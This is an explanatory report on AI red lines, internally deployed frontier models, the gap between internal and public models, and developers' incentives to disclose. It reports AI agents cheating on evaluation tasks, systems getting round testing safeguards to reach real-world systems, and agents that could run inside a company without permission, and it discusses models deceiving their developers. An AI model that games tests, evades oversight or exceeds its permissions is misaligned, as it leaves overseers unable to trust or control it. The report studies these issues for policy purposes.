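# Unreleased and internally deployed AI models, and whether breaches of AI red lines reveal themselves

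## What is a self-revealing breach, and what is an internally deployed model?

AI red lines are rules that forbid an AI capability, behaviour or use outright. Scientists, campaigners and some politicians have proposed them for AI systems that copy themselves, for example, or that help people build biological weapons. Such rules need a way to find out who has broken them. Inspectors and instruments can do much of this, but violators of some prohibitions also help expose themselves because they want credit or customers, which they can't get in secret. A violation that becomes known this way is a self-revealing breach. AI violations may stay hidden because frontier developers (the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day) can use a new model inside the company first and may never sell it.

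### The gene-edited babies

On 25 November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced on YouTube the birth of twin girls from embryos whose DNA he had altered. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable the gene CCR5. Losing that gene makes it harder for HIV to enter cells, according to *Human genome editing*. Changes to an embryo can pass to later generations. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* quotes a 2015 international summit, which agreed that clinical use of such editing would be "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it.

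He had hidden the work well until the announcement. According to *Making sense of it all*, investigators in Guangdong province concluded that he had organised a secret team from June 2016, recruited eight couples with forged ethical review papers and sent other people to take the couples' blood tests. Even the doctors who implanted the embryos did not know about the editing, Sixth Tone reported from the court case. He did not enter the trial in a Chinese clinical database until 8 November 2018, well after the research had begun, according to Discover's *Chinese Scientist Claims He's Created World's First Gene-Edited Babies*.

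In an Associated Press interview printed by the Taipei Times (2018), he spoke of a responsibility to "make it an example" as well as a first. The court that convicted him found that he had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain", according to Chinese state media quoted by Scientific American. Either motive required publicity, which he arranged in advance. On stage in Hong Kong he apologised that the results had "leaked", but his representatives had approached a reporter months earlier and allowed filming in his laboratory, and he timed the news for two days before a summit on gene editing, according to KFF Health News' *I Feel Proud*. A few people therefore knew before the public did, but he still controlled when the public found out.

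His university opened an investigation within about a day, Offord reported in *Claim of First Gene-Edited Babies Triggers Investigation*. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), in a case that by then involved three children.

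Other breaches can be detected without a confession. An underground nuclear test, for example, sends waves through the earth that seismographs in other countries can pick up. At the opposite extreme, a laboratory that grows a forbidden pathogen and keeps it in a freezer looks like any other laboratory from the outside. The embryo editing was much closer to the pathogen case, since it fooled even the doctors in the room.

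Relying on violators to reveal themselves works only if they gain by telling, what they tell is enough to show the breach, and the news comes early enough for others to respond.

He Jiankui met the first condition, at least as he must have seen it beforehand. His prison sentence will have changed the calculation for anyone tempted to follow him. This is a drawback of this kind of detection, because punishing a violator who confessed gives the next one a reason to keep quiet. He met the second condition only in part. He had not published the work in a journal, nobody independent had confirmed his claim, and some experts doubted it, so the provincial investigation had to establish the facts.

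Whether he met the third depends on what the response was supposed to achieve. The news came 29 months after he began assembling the team, when the twins were already born and a second pregnancy had probably begun. That was too late for three children but early enough to matter for the rest of the field. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that the summit's organisers declared the risks still too great for clinical trials, and that well-known geneticists, including Eric Lander and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called for a moratorium. Supporters of some AI red lines fear that the harms involved could be irreversible the first time, and for those red lines a late announcement is worth much less.

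One case is also weak evidence of how often violators come forward, because a scientist who did the same thing and kept quiet would be missing from the record.

### From training run to public release

A model becomes visible to outsiders only gradually. The developer first trains it by running huge amounts of data through a neural network on thousands of chips, usually for weeks or months, and repeatedly adjusting the network's numerical settings to improve its answers. Outsiders can see the data centre, its power supply and perhaps the orders for chips, but they can't tell from these which model is in training or how capable it is becoming, partly because the same kinds of chips are also used to serve existing customers.

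During training, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, known as checkpoints. Staff compare them, drop some and train others further for particular jobs, so one training run can produce several models. Some of these may not have been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders normally learn about them only if the company describes them. A version that crosses a red line might not be the one the company sells.

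Internal testing comes next, or happens at the same time. Staff measure what the model can do, including whether it can break into computers or give useful help with a pathogen. A developer that learns its model has a forbidden capability will often learn it during this testing. A properly sealed test leaves no outside trace, but seals sometimes fail. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement signed by national leaders and published by the President of the Republic of Finland in September, cites AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The owners of the systems they accessed have a chance to notice the intrusion.

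The company may then start using the model for real work, as distinct from training or testing it, which is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines the term slightly more broadly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and legislators have their own definitions. According to the paper, the internal version can have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get, some staff have privileged access to it, and the company can apply it to its most valuable work, above all AI research.

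That last use is central to their argument that the strongest models will appear inside companies first. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour these companies employ. A company that automates part of their work gains a lead over its competitors, which it can use to get further ahead. Selling the model widely gives some of that advantage away. So Stix and colleagues thought it likely that a growing number of systems would stay inside the company, possibly for as long as they were in use. They acknowledged that outsiders could check little of this, and they knew of no public evidence either way on whether companies used internal systems with minimal scrutiny.

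An outsider sees, at most, the effects of internal deployment. For example, products may arrive sooner than expected, or the company may publish a result that its public models could not have produced. Neither shows everything the internal model can do, and faster progress may have other causes, such as more chips or better staff.

Some models go on to restricted release, in which only selected outside organisations get access. These organisations can test the model, though they may have signed agreements about what they can publish. After public release, anyone, including researchers, can test the model without asking the developer, but only in the version the developer chose to sell, with its safeguards in place.

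These stages overlap, and a model can stop at any of them. Staff may use a checkpoint for daily work while training continues. A model counts as unreleased until the public can use it, even if the developer has announced its name and published its test scores. The time between a model's first internal use and its public release is its release lag, during which the public depends heavily on what the developer chooses to disclose.

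### The proposed red lines

Two sets of proposals matter most here. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research organisation FAR.AI. In September 2025, two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The signatories ask governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026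 but don't endorse a particular list. The organisers offer examples, which the table lists beside the Beijing lines.

| Subject | Beijing scientists (2024) | Global Call examples (2025) | Can a model cross it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication and self-improvement | No system able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | No development or deployment of systems able to do so without human authorisation | Yes |
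| Weapons of mass destruction | No system that substantially increases anyone's ability to design them | No deployment of systems that help people develop them | Yes in the Beijing version; in the other, only if internal use counts as deployment |
| Cyberattack | No system able to carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own | No uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Yes in the Beijing version; in the other, only if it gets out |
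| Seeking power | No actions that unduly increase the system's own power | None | Yes |
| Deceiving designers or regulators | No system able to mislead them consistently about the lines above | None | Yes |
| Shutdown | None | No development of systems that people cannot stop at once after losing control | Yes |
| Mass persuasion, posing as human, harm to children | None | No use for these purposes | Rarely: these need contact with the public |
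| Nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance | None | No use for these purposes | Yes, if a government has access: these need no public release |

Whether a model breaches a red line depends heavily on how the line is worded. The Beijing scientists mostly prohibited abilities, so a model that could carry out a devastating cyberattack on its own would breach their line as soon as it gained that ability, even if it was confined to a data centre and had harmed no one. The Global Call's example concerns uncontrolled release, so the same model would not breach it while it remained confined. Even if the developer published a full and honest account of the model, readers would still disagree about whether it described a breach.

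Internal deployment is most likely to test the red line against self-improvement, because AI research is what companies most want their internal models to do. The Beijing scientists counted creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability as self-improvement, and they required both human approval and human assistance. The Global Call's example requires only authorisation. If managers approve a programme in which AI systems design, train and test the company's next model with no human help, then on a plain reading it breaches the Beijing wording of 2024 but may well satisfy the Global Call's wording of 2025. He Jiankui's breach led to a birth he could announce, but this one would have no obvious date, because the human share of the work would shrink gradually.

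The red line on deception raises a different difficulty. He Jiankui knew what he had done, but a developer whose model consistently misleads it about the model's abilities does not know about the breach, so it cannot confess even if it is willing to.

The red lines on use are easier for outsiders to police, though not in every case. People targeted by a manipulation campaign can complain about it, but they may not know which model produced it, and a developer could use an unreleased one. Military and surveillance uses need a government customer, and governments have their own reasons for secrecy.

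Governments have gone furthest on red lines that concern how AI is used. The Global Call points out that the US and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, that all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance by AI, and that the European Union bans certain AI applications outright. For self-replication and shutdown, it cites scientists' consensus statements and a set of civil-society guidelines, and more generally the companies' own safety policies. The lines on weapons have some official support, since the biological and chemical weapons conventions apply with or without AI. Official support is therefore weakest for several of the lines that a model could cross without being noticed.

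The diplomacy of 2026 has not closed that gap. In June the G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on a safer digital space for minors, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* noted that their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own reporting framework for AI. The September call for control had 22 signatories at publication, none of them American or Chinese. They want mandatory testing before deployment. They also want countries to explore an international institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", though someone would first have to tell the institution that this had happened.

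On 9 November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada published. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That timetable extends well past the Global Call's deadline. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for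 AI* (2026).

The Beijing scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers to bear the burden of showing that their systems would not cross a red line. The organisers of the Global Call suggest an international verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither group planned to rely on developers to admit breaches, but without such measures, detecting a breach depends much more on voluntary disclosure.

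Developers have also begun to suggest their own limits. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed "common limits" on development that companies would promise not to pass until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The limits would be based on perplexity, among other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Its logarithm is the average surprise per token (a word or piece of a word), calculated over N tokens as −(1/N) × the sum of log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

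A limit like this could apply during training, long before any release. But Davidmanheim objects that the raw numbers are not comparable between companies, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, they score 0.70 and 0.54 per token. A common unit, such as surprise per character, would solve this problem, but it would not help outsiders, because only the developer can run the measurement on a model it keeps to itself.

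## How far ahead of public models are the ones inside companies?

The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the best internal model and the best public one on the same date. If the gap is small, anyone will soon be able to test what internal models can do in public products. If it is large, or if the strongest models are never released, outsiders will be checking red lines against models that are well behind. Two disclosures in 2026 gave outsiders some idea of the gap's size. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the internal models of four companies, and Anthropic described a model that it did not plan to release. The evidence suggests that internal models led by months rather than years on general tests, and probably by more in AI research, the ability that matters most for the red line on self-improvement.

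### METR's study of four companies

The pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models from between 16 February and 16 March, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these included four METR benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

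METR assessed each company as a whole, independently of any product launch. Outside testers have usually looked at a single model around the time of its release, which would miss any model that stayed inside the company. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The companies could limit which facts METR published but had no say over its conclusions. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report using only the information it was allowed to disclose. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. They could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

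Until a company approved the release of its information, it could also withdraw without METR telling anyone. A company whose model looked alarming could have left without readers knowing it had taken part. METR acknowledged other compromises too. It depends on good relations with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities. The report is therefore much better evidence about the four companies as a group than about which of them was ahead, or by how much.

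METR mainly asked whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) could start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not keep running against a determined effort to stop them. METR also found that agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, for example, agents must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents did much worse on tasks that needed strategic judgement or an understanding of what an opponent might do.

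METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model completes tasks of that length half the time. The public model Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a forecaster who warns against taking the number literally. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) reports that the most capable models in METR's study completed almost all of its software tasks, even ones that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon should fail about half of 12-hour tasks, so the strongest models in the study were probably ahead of Opus 4.6.

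It is hard to say how far ahead the internal models are. Once a model completes nearly every task in a test, the test can't distinguish it from a much better one. Some successes were also suspect, because agents often tried to cheat on the hardest tasks, and METR found cheating in runs that had looked successful.

The size of the gap also depends on which public model is used for comparison. On 26 March, ten days after METR's assessment window closed, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was testing a new model, which the company called "the most capable we've built to date". This was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its test results at length, is dated 7 April, but only selected organisations could use the model. So when METR published its findings on 19 May, Mythos Preview had been publicly documented but not publicly released.

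Internal models look less far ahead when compared with the best documented model than with the best released one. A small gap between internal and documented models is also less reassuring, because outsiders can read a documented model's scores but can't repeat the tests or look for abilities that the developer didn't think to measure. A company could close that gap entirely by publishing more documents, without changing which models the public can use. 80,000 Hours noted that METR did not say whether Mythos Preview was among the models it had tested.

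### Anthropic's Model 2

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, gives a more specific example. The report, a periodic assessment of the dangers of Anthropic's models, covered two models that the public had not heard of. Anthropic considered Model 1 broadly similar to models it had already announced. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had announced.

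Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, for agents and for generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of "many different exploratory versions" of models that it routinely trains and tests but doesn't intend to release. Outsiders don't know how many others there were or what they could do.

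Anthropic measured Model 2's lead in two ways and got very different answers. The first was CoBench, an internal test of 449 research and engineering problems from Anthropic's own work. The scores below come from *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| Model | Who could use it | CoBench score | Equivalent number of problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
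| Mythos Preview | Anthropic and selected organisations | 54.8% | 246 |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic and selected partners; the public had Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards | 50.3% | 226 |
| Model 2 | Anthropic only | 62.8% | 282 |

Model 2's lead of 12.5 percentage points over Mythos 5 is too large to be luck. If each model tried each problem once, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 3.3 points. Anthropic estimated that a system able to fully replace its technical staff would score at least 85%, and Model 2's lead is about a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and that threshold.

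The second measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The research organisation Epoch AI uses 37 benchmarks in the public version, and Anthropic probably uses a larger internal set, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* On this index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error.

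How much time 1.5 points represents depends on how fast the index was rising. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's results, Anthropic's models had been gaining 15 to 16 points a year before the recent speed-up. At that rate, Model 2 was about five weeks ahead. Growth since the speed-up was 29 or 67 points a year, depending on which model Anthropic treated as the turning point, which would make the lead 19 or 8 days. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentaries on AI companies' documents, estimated the lead at about a month but guessed that this was too low.

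One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic built Model 2 for its own work. Mowshowitz suspects that the company did not bother to give it the general skills that customers want. A model like that would do well on Anthropic's research problems and gain little on a broad index. Training on Anthropic's own code and methods could have the same effect, since CoBench tests these.

Tests that are too easy can also understate a model's improvement. Suppose a model improves enough to raise its score from 50.3% to 62.8% on a test of medium difficulty. On the standard logistic curve, which relates ability to the chance of solving a problem, the same improvement would raise its score on an easier test from 98% to only 98.8%. A few mistakes in the answer key could hide a difference that small. Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases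 in its models' capabilities, so an index that relies on such tests may miss some of Model 2's lead.

Mythos Preview beat the newer Mythos 5 by 4.5 points on CoBench, although on the general index Mythos 5 led Mythos Preview by more than Model 2 led Mythos 5. With 449 problems, the 4.5-point gap could be chance. But it could also mean that a model's CoBench score depends a good deal on what Anthropic trained it for. In that case, a high score is much better evidence of a model's usefulness to Anthropic's researchers than of its general ability.

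Usefulness to researchers is the relevant measure for the red line on self-improvement. On work like Anthropic's own research, the model was clearly better than anything the company had announced. But a regulator who looked only at the general index would have seen a lead of a few weeks and might well have ignored it.

The comparison leaves out other developers' models, so Model 2's lead over the best public model from any company could have been smaller than its lead over Anthropic's own. CoBench can't settle this because only Anthropic runs it. The figures were also a month old when published, because the risk report covered the period up to 15 July. Outside checking was limited. METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what people want. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,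 Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not include tests of Model 2.

### How long models stay inside

Release lags offer another way to estimate the gap, but companies rarely publish the date when staff first used a model. Most known lags are therefore measured from some other event, such as the end of training or the first announcement.

GPT-4 is the best-known early case. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. For much of that winter, the public was trying out ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, while OpenAI already had GPT-4.

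Google DeepMind kept AlphaEvolve to itself for longer. The system uses language models to write programs, tests them and improves on the best ones. When Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025, the company revealed that Google's data centres had for more than a year been running a scheduling method AlphaEvolve discovered. The case shows that a company can use AI to improve its own computing for over a year before outsiders learn about it. It doesn't show that Google had a secret model a year ahead of its public ones, because AlphaEvolve is a system built around models rather than a model itself.

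More recent lags look shorter, at least for models that companies meant to sell. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, just under four months after announcing it in December 2024, though staff must have had some version of it before the announcement. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, but the time between releases doesn't show how long a company held each model. A company can release a model every few months while each one spends half a year inside the company, if those periods overlap.

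The lag for Mythos Preview is harder to measure because both its start and its end are unclear. Anthropic was testing the model by 26 March 2026 and may have started using it well before then. The public never got it in the form that selected organisations did, but by August had access to Fable 5, one of two configurations of a newer model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The other configuration, Mythos 5, lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to trusted partners. The lag therefore varied by ability, since the public could use the new model for ordinary programming while its more dangerous skills remained restricted, possibly permanently.

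Safety concerns can also lengthen the lag before a model's release. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios. Lags may therefore be longest for the models most likely to breach a red line. If so, the average lag across all releases would understate how long such a breach could stay out of public view.

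### What a lag is worth

A lag of a few months matters more when AI is improving quickly. METR's latest estimate, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If public models lag internal ones by L months and time horizons double every D months, an internal model's time horizon should be roughly 2^(L/D) times the public one's.

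The table applies this to three lags. For comparison, the last column uses a horizon doubling time of seven months, close to the average for 2019 to 2025.

| Release lag | Factor if horizons double every 3.6 months | Internal horizon if the public one is 27 hours | Factor if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 40 hours | 1.2 |
| 3.6 months | 2 | 54 hours | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 86 hours | 1.8 |

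With a six-month lag, the public would be using models that can do about three eight-hour days of skilled work at a time, while company staff would have models that can do more than two working weeks' worth. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates of any company's actual lead, because the calculation depends on several assumptions that could be wrong.

The formula assumes that the model a company releases in six months will be the same one its staff are using today. But companies often keep training a model after they start using it. The model then gains some of its final ability between then and release, and the formula overstates today's gap. A company may also weaken the model before release by adding safeguards, in which case the formula understates the gap.

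Progress is also less smooth than the formula implies. Between the release of Opus 4.6 in early February and the announcement of Mythos Preview two months later, Anthropic's best score on its capability index rose by roughly 8 points. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, a gain of that size had previously taken about six months. A February forecast that assumed steady growth would have badly underestimated Mythos Preview.

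The biggest doubt about the time horizon is what it measures, since doubling it does not mean doubling a model's ability to run a research programme. METR's trend comes largely from software tasks with easily checked answers, and models improve fastest on these because developers can train them on such tasks automatically. Models are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

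In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a stronger version of this objection using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work with AI. He looked at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times the length OpenAI measured in real internal work and 41 times the length Google measured. If that ratio were constant, it would not affect the conversion, because internal models would still be ahead by the same factor. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If he is right about the growth rate, a six-month lag amounts to a much smaller gap in practice than the table suggests.

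The formula doesn't apply to a model like Model 2, which has no release date and therefore no lag to measure. For such models, the gap lasts until a public model from the same company or a competitor catches up.

### Is the gap widening?

Competition gives companies a reason to release good models quickly. An unreleased model earns no money from customers, and a rival may release something just as good in the meantime. On the day Anthropic revealed Model 2, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open model that came close to Fable 5 in coding and agent tasks, according to the Yicai report. If rivals are that close, a company that holds back its best models for long will lose customers. Model 2's small lead on the general index fits this view.

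But the argument only works if customers want the strongest model. Yicai also cited data from Ramp, a company that tracks business payments, showing that Fable 5 made up 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models. Customers chose models by price and task, and spent most of their money on weaker ones. Mowshowitz sees Fable 5's low adoption as a reason for Anthropic to hold back something even stronger. As Stix and colleagues argued, a company may also gain more by using a model to speed up its own research than by selling it. Competition would then encourage companies to keep their strongest models secret while still releasing a steady stream of cheaper ones.

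The main evidence that the gap is widening is that AI progress seems to have accelerated. METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. When Mowshowitz added recent internal models to the public ones in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. He argued that someone looking only at public models could still believe that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

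This is evidence about how fast Anthropic is moving, and only indirectly about the gap. The figures come from one company and rely heavily on one index, the same one that showed Model 2 barely ahead of Mythos 5. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

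The two views can be reconciled, because the capability gap can widen while the release lag stays the same. If a company always releases its models three months after it starts using them, its internal models would have been ahead by a factor of about 1.35 when time horizons doubled every seven months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor is about 1.8. Competition may well limit how long a company can wait, but faster progress means each month of delay adds more to the gap. On the available evidence, this seems the most likely situation for models that companies intend to sell, though there is too little evidence to say whether the lags themselves are getting longer. Competition sets no release deadline for models that companies never sell.

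Outsiders lack most of the information they would need to measure the gap better. METR regularly posts time-horizon results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but only for public models, and it warns that it may publish them some time after a release or skip a model entirely. Outsiders usually don't know when staff began using a model or how many exploratory versions exist. Even an evaluator with good access depends on the company to identify its strongest model. METR's pilot covered four companies, which did not include xAI or any Chinese developer, so it provides no information about their internal models.

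Another part of the gap would remain even if every company released its models immediately, because developers can run far more copies of a model than ordinary customers can, and for far longer. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests as a rough figure that companies use "like 10,000x more compute" on their own AI than the public does. A large team of agents working for weeks may solve problems that a single copy can't, so a model that looks safely short of a red line when a customer tests it might cross that line when its developer runs it across a whole data centre.

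## What does a developer gain or lose by announcing a model it does not sell?

Outsiders would understand the capability gap much better if developers told them about every strong model they had. Whether developers will do that depends on what they gain from it. Scientists who want credit and companies that want customers have to show people what they have made, but a model that speeds up its developer's research benefits the company even if nobody outside has heard of it. Developers still have several good reasons to talk about models they don't sell, though those reasons might not be enough if an announcement amounted to admitting a breach of a red line.

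### The choice in numbers

Suppose a company uses a model for its own research, and let V be the value of that use. Announcing the model brings a benefit b, such as prestige, and a loss c, because rivals and thieves also learn that the model exists. The announcement may also lead to a penalty, and the expected penalty s is the penalty's size multiplied by the chance that the announcement leads to it.

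If the company stays silent, it gets V. If it announces the model, it gets V + b − c − s. Both payoffs include V, so the company does better by announcing only if b is greater than c + s.

If b is 10 and c is 5, announcing leaves the company 5 better off when there is no penalty and 15 worse off when the expected penalty is 20. These differences are the same whether V is 100 or a million. The table sets V at 100 and compares the company with a violator whose work is worth nothing until the public knows about it.

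| Violator | Expected penalty | Result of announcing | Result of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company using a model internally | 0 | 105 | 100 | Announce |
| Company using a model internally | 20 | 85 | 100 | Stay silent |
| Someone whose work pays only in public | 0 | 105 | 0 | Announce |
| Someone whose work pays only in public | 20 | 85 | 0 | Announce |

He Jiankui was close to the second kind of violator, since secret embryo editing would have brought him no fame. An expected penalty above 105 would keep such a violator quiet, but it would also make the violation not worth committing. The company keeps quiet once the expected penalty passes 5, but it still uses the model. So a penalty that falls only on those who announce can lead the company to hide its breach rather than avoid it.

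The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured b or c for a real company. But there is enough evidence to say what each includes and roughly when one is likely to outweigh the other.

### What the news costs

Competitors can learn a lot from a short announcement. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers what developers would risk by describing the models they use internally. Details of how a model relates to the company's other models could reveal a new training run well before any release. A description of what staff use the model for could give competitors new ideas. If a company revealed that it was moving much of its computing power to internal work, competitors might feel they had to speed up their own automated AI research.

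Stix and colleagues expected secrecy to become more attractive as companies approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than humans. If the first company to build AGI gains a lead that nobody can close, a company has good reason to keep competitors from using its best models or learning about them. Stix and colleagues thought that using its models internally could give a company with hundreds of AI researchers the equivalent of tens of millions of researchers.

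Much of the case for keeping models internal concerns only access to them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on internal models published by AI Frontiers, asks why a company would give competitors tools that could accelerate its own research. That is a good reason not to sell a model, but a press release doesn't give competitors those tools. Nor does it enable distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, because that requires the answers themselves. These arguments explain why a company might never release a model, but they add little to c.

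The effect on theft is harder to assess. According to AI Frontiers, a foreign government that wanted to catch up with the leading developers would have to steal an internal model, because waiting for the public release would leave it months behind. Thieves can learn from an announcement that there is something new to steal. But the leading developers are obvious targets anyway, and access to internal models can leak by accident, as it did in July 2025 when a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's. An announcement probably adds little risk unless it includes technical details.

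Governments may also respond to the news. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported ways to get around the models' safeguards. The Commerce Department had often used private letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but an order this broad was unprecedented.

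The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes concern among developers and their customers about how willing the government had become to intervene.

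Both interventions concerned models that companies had released or were rolling out, so they are better evidence about the risks of selling a strong model than about the risks of announcing one. A cautious developer might take them as a reason to keep its next model internal. They also show that s is hard for a company to estimate. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had already designated a supply-chain risk. A company on bad terms with the government may expect a worse response than its rivals would get to the same announcement.

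An announcement can attract criticism even if no government responds. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may draw public or regulatory scrutiny by admitting that its models work with little human oversight. After Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an analyst told Axios that the company would most likely reach AGI first because others were slowing down and it had not committed to pausing internally.

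Some customers who hear about a better model will want it, and the company may not have enough chips to serve them. Others may put off buying the current model, hoping the better one will arrive soon.

Developers can reduce many of these drawbacks by choosing what to say. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish summaries, delay sensitive facts and give the details only to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. This would protect most trade secrets. But the researchers concede that a company can't remove the risk that regulators will dislike what they learn, the drawback that matters most for red lines.

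### What the news brings in

Frontier developers need enormous sums of money, and investors can't value a model they haven't heard of. In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the core of Anthropic's business plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. By his count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing.

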